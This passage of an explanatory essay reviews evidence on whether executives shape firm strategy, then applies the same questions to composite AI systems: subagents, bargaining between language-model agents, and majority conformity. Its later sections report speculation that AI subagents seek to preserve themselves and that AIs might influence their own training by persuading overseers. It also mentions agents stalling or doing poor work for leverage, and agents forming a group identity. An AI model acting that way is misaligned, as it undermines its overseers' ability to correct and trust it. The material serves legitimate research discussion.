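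Boards' selection of executives to fit a strategy can by itself produce a strong correlation between executives' backgrounds and what their firms do. In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, half have boards that want to grow by acquisition. Those firms buy two businesses a year and the others buy none, whoever runs them. If 80% of the boards that want acquisitions appoint a finance executive, but only 20% of the other boards do, finance-led firms will average 1.6 acquisitions a year, four times the average of 0.4 at the rest, even though executives' backgrounds have no effect on how many businesses a firm buys.

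When an executive is chosen to fit a strategy, the goal is still set by whoever makes the appointment. In 2012, the hedge fund manager William Ackman campaigned to replace the chief executive of Canadian Pacific Railway. He argued that the company's main problem was its high operating costs, and proposed Hunter Harrison, who had run Canadian National Railway very efficiently. Harrison got the job. Ackman wanted to cut costs before Harrison arrived, but he needed someone with Harrison's skills to do it.

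Upper echelons theory, as Hambrick restated it in 2007, can be right even when selection and reverse causality also occur. A banker who runs a firm and believes in acquisitions may buy three companies and expand the finance department to manage them. The board may then look for a successor who knows how to run acquired businesses. The banker's beliefs changed the firm, but the successor's background would be correlated with acquisitions even if it had no effect of its own.

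### Executives who move between firms

The same event can cause both a change of chief executive and a new strategy, so comparing a firm before and after the change does not show whether the new executive caused the strategy. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015) covers 3,365 changes of chief executive from 1993 to 2009. A fall in an industry's performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the chance that a board would force its chief executive out. A slump could therefore force out Calder's chief executive and also stop the firm from buying rivals, which would make the successor look cautious.

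Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed slightly more than 500 American executives who had worked for at least two large firms, for at least three years at each. We cannot separate an executive's influence from her firm's lasting habits if she stays at one firm. But if two firms each buy more businesses than usual during her time with them, her own style becomes a more plausible explanation.

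They first controlled for each firm's usual practice, the year and changing conditions such as the firm's size, then added an average for each executive to the model. For the number of acquisitions, this raised adjusted R-squared from 25% to 36%. Chief executives accounted for only 3 of those 11 points. Most of the rest came from chief operating officers and heads of divisions, which is evidence against treating a firm's acquisitions as the chief executive's choice.

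Executives also seemed to differ in how they pursued growth. Those whose firms made more acquisitions tended to spend less on equipment and research, and their firms earned lower returns. This looks more like a difference in goals or beliefs than in skill alone.

Bertrand and Schoar also tested whether boards had hired executives to continue a strategy already under way. They checked how well an executive's record at the first firm predicted the second firm's behaviour, both after the executive arrived and in the three years before.

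| Policy | After arrival | Three years before arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Research spending | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Debt | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Return on assets | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The 0.49 means that if the first firm had made one more acquisition a year than expected, the second made about half an acquisition more than expected once the executive was there. There was no such relationship before the executive arrived, so the second firm had not already begun to change. But its board may have planned the change and waited for the right person to carry it out. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged that firms do not choose executives at random and wrote that they were not trying to estimate a causal effect.

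Later researchers doubted that these styles existed. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated the analysis and generally found weaker effects. They then shuffled the data so that it placed executives at firms in periods when they had not worked there, and the results were generally as strong as with the real data. As with Fitza's random profits, a model that estimates a separate average for each of hundreds of executives can fit chance variation well.

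This undermines the rise in R-squared more than it undermines the link between an executive's two jobs, since an accident at one firm should not recur at the next. But *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) disputes that link too, concluding that executives do not transfer styles from one employer to another.

### Real and placebo transitions

Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025) built a check for chance into the main analysis of *CEOs and Firm Performance*, which uses administrative records of all Hungarian firms and their chief executives from 1992 to 2022. Chance is a particular problem in these data because many of the executives served only briefly.

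Suppose luck moves each firm's productivity up or down by about 10% a year, and nothing else changes. We take firms that kept the same chief executive for eight years and pretend that each one appointed a new leader after the fourth year. By chance, about half of the firms will be more productive in the last four years than in the first four. If we label the imaginary newcomers at those firms "better", productivity will seem to rise by about 5.6% when they take over. A researcher who sorts real successions in the same way will find a similar rise even if every chief executive is equally good.

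Koren and colleagues therefore compared real successions with placebo transitions, fake changes of leader that they assigned at random to firms with stable leadership. The placebo transitions show how large a jump can arise by chance. They conclude that a chief executive who is better than the previous one raises a firm's performance by 3%, and a worse one lowers it by 2%. Changes of chief executive contributed 30% of the growth in the variance of productivity over firms' first ten years.

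Their model also assigns strategic decisions to owners and operational decisions to chief executives. For example, an owner might decide whether a bakery should open a second shop, while the chief executive decides how to staff the first. Without this separation, a researcher could credit a new chief executive with growth caused by the owner investing more money at the same time.

The 3% therefore measures how well chief executives run a business whose direction someone else has set. It is compatible with owners choosing all of a firm's main goals. But this split between setting the direction and running the business is an assumption of the model. It probably fits a small firm with one owner better than a large company with thousands of shareholders, where the chief executive often proposes the strategy.

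Placebo transitions correct for chance but not for selection, because Hungarian owners decided when to replace a chief executive and whom to appoint. A firm that changes its leader may be about to change in other ways that a firm with stable leadership is not.

### Departures that boards did not choose

A chief executive's death or sudden illness can come at a time unrelated to the firm's plans. Fee and colleagues used such exogenous departures to test whether chief executives have personal styles. If they impose their own preferences, a firm's policies should change unusually sharply when one leaves, because the successor will want something different. The changes could go in different directions at different firms, so the researchers measured their size. An earlier draft, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), describes a panel of 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007.

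Fee and colleagues found that policies did not change unusually much after exogenous departures but did after ordinary ones, which suggests that the large changes occur when a board wants them. The changes after ordinary departures were larger where the firm could probably draw on a deeper pool of candidates. The size of the pool should not matter if the new leader made no difference, so they suggest that executives' styles do affect policy, but that boards anticipate the effect and choose accordingly.

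The board would then set the general direction, and the executive would carry it out. After an executive dies, a board that is content with its strategy can look for a similar replacement. The absence of sharp changes after deaths is therefore weak evidence that executives are all alike, but it is evidence against the idea that they routinely impose goals their boards did not expect.

Share prices give a quicker measure of a leader's value to shareholders. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, studied 240 American chief executives who died unexpectedly in office between 1950 and 2009. They compared each firm's share return, from the day of the death to three trading days later, with an estimate of what it would have been without the death.

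The average size of the gap, ignoring direction, was 3.02% in 1950–1969, 5.22% in 1970–1989 and 7.89% in 1990–2009. The share price rose after 100 of the 240 deaths, and gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Quigley and colleagues interpret the widening gap as evidence that shareholders came to see chief executives as more influential.

Some of the increase may have been unrelated to chief executives. The average gap after the death of a board chair who was not chief executive also rose, from 2.44% to 4.29%. Quigley and colleagues cite research showing that stock markets had not become much more volatile, but individual shares can become more volatile even if the market as a whole does not. Shareholders may also be wrong about how much a leader matters.

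Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, compared shareholders' judgments of chief executives with how firms fared after those executives died. Their sample covers 449 deaths of American chief executives from 1980 to 2012, 152 of them sudden. In the four days around a sudden death, share prices moved by an average of 3.6 percentage points more than usual. Among the third of firms with the worst price reactions, the three-year failure rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than among similar firms. Among the third with the best reactions, it was 5.7 percentage points lower. Profitability also tended to move in the same direction as the share price had.

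Average profitability barely changed after sudden deaths, as Fee and colleagues had also found, but this was because some firms did much better and others much worse. Sales growth, dividends and cash holdings also changed by unusually large amounts. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual changes in profitability after deaths that followed an illness. These illnesses lasted 192 days on average where their start was known, so boards often had time to prepare. Fee and colleagues had combined both kinds of death in a sample of 109, which could have hidden the effects of the sudden ones.

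These results also show that boards do not always choose leaders who fit. If every firm had the chief executive who was best for its shareholders, no chief executive's death should raise the share price. But prices rose by an average of 4.39% when a chief executive over 65 died, and by 7.04% when an older chief executive who died was also the founder. Entrenchment could explain why these people were still in office. If so, perhaps neither the board nor the shareholders were setting the firm's goals.

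When an executive dies suddenly, the timing of the departure is close to random, but the board still chooses the successor. Studies of these deaths therefore compare the old leader with the replacement the board could find, and cannot show what would happen if the board had to appoint someone at random.

### Chief executives in hospital

Researchers can avoid the successor problem by studying chief executives who are temporarily absent but keep their jobs. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, did this in Denmark, where they could match companies' accounts and the names of their chief executives with hospital records, which include the diagnosis and length of each stay. The state funds more than 95% of hospital spending, so an executive's medical bills are unlikely to affect the firm's results.

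When chief executives were hospitalized, their firms' profitability and investment fell and financial distress became more likely. The hospitalization of other senior executives did not have similar effects. Because the same person led the firm before and after, the board's choice of leader cannot explain these changes. Reverse causality, in which a failing firm makes its chief executive ill, is less plausible for an injury than for a stress-related illness.

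This is strong evidence that chief executives' work matters, but much less evidence that their preferences do. If Calder's chief executive spent a month in hospital, its profits might fall by the same amount whether the job was held by the banker or by an engineer. Investment could also fall just because nobody was available to sign the contracts.

### The search for valid instruments

Economists often deal with endogeneity by finding an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Suppose boards toss a coin to choose between a finance executive and an engineer, but some ignore the result. After heads, 70% of firms appoint the finance executive, compared with 40% after tails. If firms that got heads then make an average of 0.15 more acquisitions a year than firms that got tails, the estimated effect of appointing a finance executive instead of an engineer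 is 0.15 divided by 0.30, or 0.5 acquisitions a year. This estimate applies to firms whose boards followed the coin, and the effect might differ at other firms.

Boards do not choose executives at random, and most things that influence their choice also influence strategy. Fligstein found that competitors' appointments influence a firm's own, but they would not work as an instrument for the choice of executive, because a consolidating industry could lead firms both to appoint finance executives and to buy one another. A change in antitrust law would not work either, because it directly affects which companies a firm can buy.

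Bianchi and Luomaranta (2021), in *Agency Costs in Small Firms*, found that productivity in Finnish firms rose substantially when the chief executive acquired a majority stake or a majority owner became chief executive. To separate this rise from owners' decisions about when to take charge, they used a more plausible source of outside variation: changes of chief executive that followed a health shock to the chief executive's spouse.

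A spouse's illness is unlikely to depend on the firm's strategy, but it may distract the executive before any succession. The Danish results suggest that such distraction can reduce profits, so the firm might recover when a successor arrived, regardless of who owned the shares. This instrument also changes when a leader leaves, not whether the next one has a background in finance, so it can't be used to test the claim about acquisitions.

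### Executives, traits and teams

The evidence suggests that chief executives affect what happens to their firms. Sudden deaths and hospital stays are the best evidence because the board did not choose their timing, and the Hungarian results also support this conclusion after allowing for chance. The size of the effect is still disputed, as the studies of variance shares showed. It is less certain that executives choose the firm's direction, since most of this evidence concerns profits, survival or share prices.

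Showing that particular traits matter requires different evidence. If a 68-year-old accountant dies and a 50-year-old engineer takes over, the firm's new strategy could reflect age, training, personality or the board's wishes. Researchers would need many successions in which one trait differed for reasons unrelated to strategy. Bertrand and Schoar found that chief executives from older generations were generally more conservative and that chief executives with MBAs followed more aggressive strategies, but boards may have chosen them for these qualities. In Jenter and colleagues' data, the traits of the executive and the firm together explained only a small part of the reaction to a sudden death.

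*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) used the diaries of 1,114 chief executives in six countries to distinguish "leaders", who held high-level meetings with several functions, from "managers", who mostly met people one to one. Firms with leaders were more productive, but the difference appeared only after the leader was hired, with a delay of three years according to the published version. That version attributes the difference to some firms having the wrong type of chief executive for their needs, not to leaders being better everywhere. The average effect of a trait may therefore mean little without knowing which firms needed it.

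In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos use a theoretical model to show that small differences in managers' expertise can lead to very different strategies in complex environments, because managers concentrate on what they already know. Owners in the model also prefer specialists only in those environments. If real owners behave this way, they will select most carefully for background in the firms where it affects strategy most, so its effect may be hardest to isolate there.

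The claim that a team's composition affects strategy has the least support. Chief executives choose many of their colleagues, so a varied team may result from the strategy the chief executive already intends to follow. A new member also changes both how much the team's members differ and which views they hold.

Unexpected deaths could help here too. If Calder's finance director died, the team's score on the Blau index would rise from 0.72 to 0.75, because the chief executive also comes from finance. If the head of marketing died, it would fall to about 0.63. A researcher could compare many such losses across firms, choosing cases where the same function was duplicated in some teams and unique in others. But the board would soon choose a replacement, so the cleanest comparison would cover only the weeks before it did, when few firms make major strategic decisions.

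## Which subsystems would dominate the revealed goals of a composite AI system

A composite AI system is one whose behaviour results from several subsystems that may favour different outcomes. As with a firm, an observer can infer the system's revealed goals from what it does, and then ask which subsystems those goals reflect.

Suppose Calder Foods, the invented frozen-meal maker, uses four AI agents to buy its ingredients. Each agent is a program that plans and acts using a large language model, which is a neural network trained to produce text. One forecasts demand, one negotiates with suppliers, one checks suppliers' safety records, and an orchestrator assigns the work and approves purchases. The agents have separate instructions and exchange written messages, so Calder's staff can read what each one recommended and replace one without changing the others.

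The comparison with firms is more speculative for a single network than for a group of agents. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, and no designer has divided them into departments. Some parts of the network may push its decisions towards low prices and others towards safety, or it may have no parts with separate goals.

### How to tell whether a part favours a different outcome

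Agents with different jobs can still have the same aim. If Calder's safety agent rejects a cheap supplier that the negotiating agent prefers, the safety agent may only have seen records that the negotiating agent had not. Calder's staff could test this by giving both agents the same facts and having each choose separately. If the agents still chose differently across many versions of the problem, and each gave up something else to get its preferred supplier, they would probably favour different outcomes. The staff could then replace the safety agent and check whether Calder's purchases changed as they would expect from that agent's separate choices.

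In a single network, a researcher would have to find an internal component, strengthen or weaken it, and watch what changed. A component that makes the network mention food poisoning more often may just store facts about it. The evidence that the component represents an aim would be stronger if strengthening it made the network choose safer suppliers, order more tests and turn down discounts, since these are different means to the same end.

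Describing a network as a coalition doesn't show that it contains rival parts, because every network can be described that way. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes. They prove that we can split any agent that rules out no outcome into as many distinct subagents as we like. They acknowledge that the components in their theory need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

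### Critch's rule for shifting priorities

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) examined how a machine should act for two parties that differ in their beliefs as well as their goals. The parties might be people, companies or states that build the machine together. They agree in advance on a policy, which gives the machine an action for every possible history of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

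Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ for which the machine, at every step, chooses the action that maximizes

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

Here *P*₁ is the probability party 1's beliefs assign to the machine's observations so far, given its past actions. *E*₁ is how well party 1 expects its own goals to fare if the machine takes the action and then follows the policy. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the same for party 2. The machine therefore gives more priority to the goals of whichever party has better predicted the machine's observations.

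Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and party 1 assigns a probability of 0.8 to each observation that occurs, while party 2 assigns 0.4.

| Observations so far | Party 1's priority | Party 2's priority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.032 | 8 to 1 |

An early advantage slows this shift. If party 2 had started with nine times party 1's weight, it would still lead 9 to 8 after three observations but would trail 9 to 16 after four. A party with a starting weight of zero never gains priority, however well it predicts.

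Critch explains the result as a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, more than the 20 each would get from sharing. A robot that gave their goals fixed weights could not carry out this policy.

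The bet is attractive only because Alice and Bob disagree. Whatever colour the robot sees, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas sharing would have given them 40 in total. The policy is optimal by the beliefs they held when they agreed to it, but the loser may regret it.

The theorem assumes that both parties know the policy and each other's beliefs, and that they have stopped learning from their disagreement. They must also agree on which actions the machine can take, what it can observe and how many steps it will run. The machine must be able to choose between policies at random before it starts. If the parties have the same beliefs, their weights never change.

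The theorem does not determine the starting weights. A machine that serves only party 1 is also Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to bargain. Critch notes that they may have reasons to misreport their beliefs and goals. As in strategic contingencies theory, influence goes to whoever deals best with uncertainty. But a department gains power because others need its help, while the party that predicts better in Critch's model gains priority under a prior agreement, even if nobody uses its predictions.

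Critch's theorem is about parties outside the machine, so applying it to the parts of an AI system extends it beyond what he proved. Nothing shows that trained systems follow his rule. He proved what an optimal policy must do, and training may produce a policy that is far from optimal for any set of parts.

### Coalitions inside one agent

In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo treats an agent's goals as members of a coalition. He assumes that goals act like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. He also assumes that the agent has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and that bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they develop. Finally, he assumes that outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but do not dominate the agent's behaviour.

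If these assumptions hold, Ngo argues, "dumb" subagents could keep significant influence they secured earlier, even as others become highly intelligent. He gives the example of his childhood goals, which still affect his behaviour. Such subagents would keep their influence because the original bargain gave them a fixed share. Under Critch's rule, subagents instead agree to bet their influence on their predictions, so a poor predictor could lose nearly all of it.

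Ngo calls the idea speculative and vague. He finds it plausible that a broad worldview inside an AI could understand its situation, but less plausible that smaller components could. He also raises the objection that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, will change an AI's goals without its subagents' consent. He replies that future AIs might influence their training by choosing the data, by changing how they explore or think, or by persuading the people in charge. It is also unclear what would make subagents keep their agreements. A later, wiser version of the agent might be under great pressure to break a burdensome promise, though breaking it would give that version less reason to expect its own promises to last.

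Outsiders can matter in Ngo's account, as they do in Mintzberg's. A subagent that shares humans' goals might gain influence because it could warn humans about the other subagents, even if it never did. This would work only if the other subagents recognized the threat, so it depends on the most doubtful of the three assumptions.

Ngo returned to the question in 2025 and asked how subagents could share control when each has a reason to lie. If an agent follows a weighted average of its parts' reports, a part can gain by exaggerating. He suggested that subagents could bet on predictions in a market, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values. He took Critch's result as support for the market but still called the theory tentative. He was proposing how a well-organized agent might work, and did not show that any existing network contains such a market.

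### When parts gain from joining

Lee, Kondor and Ngo formalized one piece of this idea. In their model, a part's probabilities represent both what it predicts and what it favours, and its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Logarithmic pooling combines the parts' probabilities. For each outcome, it raises each part's probability to the power of that part's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A part gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

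Suppose two equally weighted parts of Calder's buying system choose among three suppliers.

| Supplier | Part 1 | Part 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 91.8% |
| B | 8% | 2% | 4.1% |
| C | 2% | 8% | 4.1% |

Combining the two parts cancels some of their disagreement over B and C and makes their shared favourite more likely, so each part's expected welfare rises from about −0.375 to −0.360.

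With only two suppliers to choose from, two parts with different probabilities can't both gain, because anything that makes one supplier more likely makes the other less likely. Lee and colleagues also prove that parts can never all gain if their probabilities are combined by a weighted average. With logarithmic pooling and three or more outcomes, all the parts can gain, but for some groups of parts no set of weights achieves this. Even when a part gains, a smaller part inside it may lose, much as a merger can benefit a division but harm its research staff.

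These results concern whether a coalition would benefit its members, not whether it would form. A network can combine components even if all of them are worse off as a result, because components don't choose whether to join. The model also implies that if developers strengthen one component while keeping the network's overall behaviour close to what it was, an opposing component may have to gain weight too. Increasing the weight of a cautious component could therefore also strengthen a reckless one, if the model's assumptions hold.

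### Who prevails when agents negotiate

Several research groups have tested whose preferences prevail when language-model agents bargain. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports on more than 5,000 games using over 30 models. The agents divided items, bargained over treaties or chose which public projects to fund. More capable agents increased the total gains but also extracted more from weaker ones. Capability gaps destabilized the treaty games less than the other two types.

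Giving models more computation to reason with did not reliably improve their results. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that greater capability stopped bringing steady gains when competition was intense. The 2026 thesis version adds preliminary evidence from games with more than two agents, where capable agents' advantages could persist and sometimes grow as agents formed coalitions or settled on an obvious compromise.

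*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise found that stronger models consistently got more from weaker ones. Some roles in the game also had an advantage, and opening proposals strongly predicted the final agreement. An agent that makes the first proposal may therefore influence the result for reasons unrelated to its ability.

General capability can matter less than training for the task. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a mid-sized model to bargain by rewarding it for its economic results. It then extracted more than twice the surplus (gains from trade) that much larger models did.

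The people who deploy an agent can also affect how much it gets. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The company that made a model predicted its gains more reliably than its capability rank did. The largest influence was how patient an agent was instructed to be, which accounted for 90% of the explained variance in how the agents divided the surplus. If the same held at Calder, whoever wrote the agents' instructions would have more influence than the most capable agent.

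These experiments are only indirect evidence about composite systems. Each agent bargained for its own side, as a buyer and a seller do, whereas Calder's agents all work for one company. Taking a larger share of a fixed sum also differs from choosing a group's goals.

### Experts and majorities

Agents that work together on one task are closer to a top management team. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four language-model agents that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one exercise, borrowed from research on human teams, the agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a shipwreck, and one agent received the experts' reasoning.

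The teams did worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. On benchmarks of difficult questions they fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%. Human teams usually match their expert's performance once they know who the expert is. The agents' main problem was that they deferred too little to an identified expert. They tended to compromise between expert and inexpert views, and larger teams did so more. But because they compromised, a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

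This is evidence against assuming that influence will go to whichever agent handles the hardest problem. However, every agent had an equal say in the final vote, so an expert could prevail only by persuading others. An orchestrator instructed to follow the expert might do better.

A majority can also sway other agents when it is wrong. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent became less accurate as more of its peers argued for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell sharply once three of them formed a majority. This happened even with a model designed to reason before answering. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups of agents benefited from following a better-informed majority, but that following a worse-informed one even once could erase the group's gain.

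Whether models conform to a majority also depends on who is in it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the unanimous wrong answers of seven peers. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Even arbitrary labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect. When told to reason step by step, the models switched in only 6.7% of trials with unlabelled peers, and most of the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

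Most of these tasks had a correct answer, so agents that followed the majority were changing a factual judgment. We can't infer that they would follow it as readily on what a system should aim for. A majority could still change a system's revealed goals by changing what its agents treat as true, for example if two agents persuaded Calder's orchestrator that a risky supplier was safe.

### Four possible sources of dominance

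Research on firms suggests four reasons why one of Calder's agents might dominate. The middle column of the table is an inference from firms.

| Source of dominance | Agent it would favour | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the critical uncertainty | The safety agent, during a contamination scare | Teams of equals defer too little to experts |
| Formal authority | The orchestrator | Instructions strongly affect bargaining, but majorities can sway an agent |
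| Control of information | Whichever agent summarizes the others' work | Knowing what others want brings little bargaining power |
| Early entrenchment | Whichever agent wrote the first plan | Opening offers predict agreements, but longer-term effects are untested |

Under strategic contingencies theory, the safety agent would gain power only if Calder could not easily replace it. The French maintenance workers were hard to replace, but Calder can copy the safety agent in minutes or give another agent the same records. Expertise may therefore bring an AI agent less power than it brings a department, even in a system whose other agents defer to experts.

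In a group of agents, formal authority seems the best guess for what determines whose goals prevail, because software can enforce it. If only the orchestrator can place orders, the safety agent cannot buy from its preferred supplier. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, warn that one part of a system may have enough capability, information and power to dictate to the rest. They recommend limits, such as narrow mandates, on orchestrators as well as the agents under them. But they are arguing for a design, and they do not measure whose preferences prevail.

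An orchestrator with authority over other agents may have little discretion. If Calder's instructions require it to buy from the cheapest supplier that passes a safety check, the goal is Calder's. This resembles Mintzberg's instrument, in which an outsider sets the target. The orchestrator may also follow its agents' reports so closely that its approval is a formality.

Control of information could then matter more than the right to approve. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could often work out what the other side valued but did not consistently use it to get better terms. That result concerns deliberate bargaining, but a summarizing agent could affect decisions without any strategy, by regularly leaving out the safety agent's doubts. At Calder, the system might appear to prefer cheap suppliers even if no agent did.

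Early entrenchment has the least evidence. The opening offers affected a single negotiation, whereas a department can stay powerful for decades. An agent's first plan might last longer if the system stored it in a shared file and later agents treated it as settled. Early training might have a similar effect inside a single network, but none of these experiments tested that.

A researcher could compare the four by giving Calder's agents a choice with no correct answer, such as two suppliers with the same price, quality and safety record. The researcher would privately instruct each agent to prefer one of the suppliers, then change one thing at a time: which agent approves the order, which one summarizes the discussion, which one speaks first, and which one has solved the most urgent problem. If the system usually chose the approving agent's supplier no matter which model had that role, formal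 authority would be the best explanation.

### Where the comparison with firms breaks down

Executives gain influence by bargaining, but training may determine how much influence each part of a network has. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the network's score, so a component can become dominant without any bargaining. This is more like a board selecting an executive than an executive building a coalition. Developers still may not get the goals they intended. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the rewards used in training to an incomplete contract and points out that we can't be sure what the resulting system is optimizing.

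Parts of an AI system also cannot quit. Orrin's head of regulatory affairs could demand a permanent veto because the firm would suffer if she left. Calder's safety agent has no other employer, and Calder can switch it off. An agent might still gain some leverage by stalling or doing poor work, but Hadfield and Koh note that developers can in principle design rewards that discourage shirking. A component inside a single network has even less leverage, unless it can influence training in the ways Ngo suggests.

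Copies of one model may share aims, whereas two executives with the same training can still be rivals for a job. Copies may also make the same mistakes, as Hadfield and Koh warn. If three independent agents are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong about 10% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single agent.

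Some evidence suggests that agents can develop a group identity. Soffer and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents called themselves "the swarm" and pressed one another to conform. In their own experiment, models followed a wrong majority in 16.4% of trials when it came from their own model family and in 13.3% when their peers were unlabelled, but the difference was not statistically significant. Belonging to the same family is a weaker tie than being an exact copy. If Calder's four agents were copies with the same aims, its purchases would match what they all favoured, and nobody could tell from those purchases which agent had the most power.
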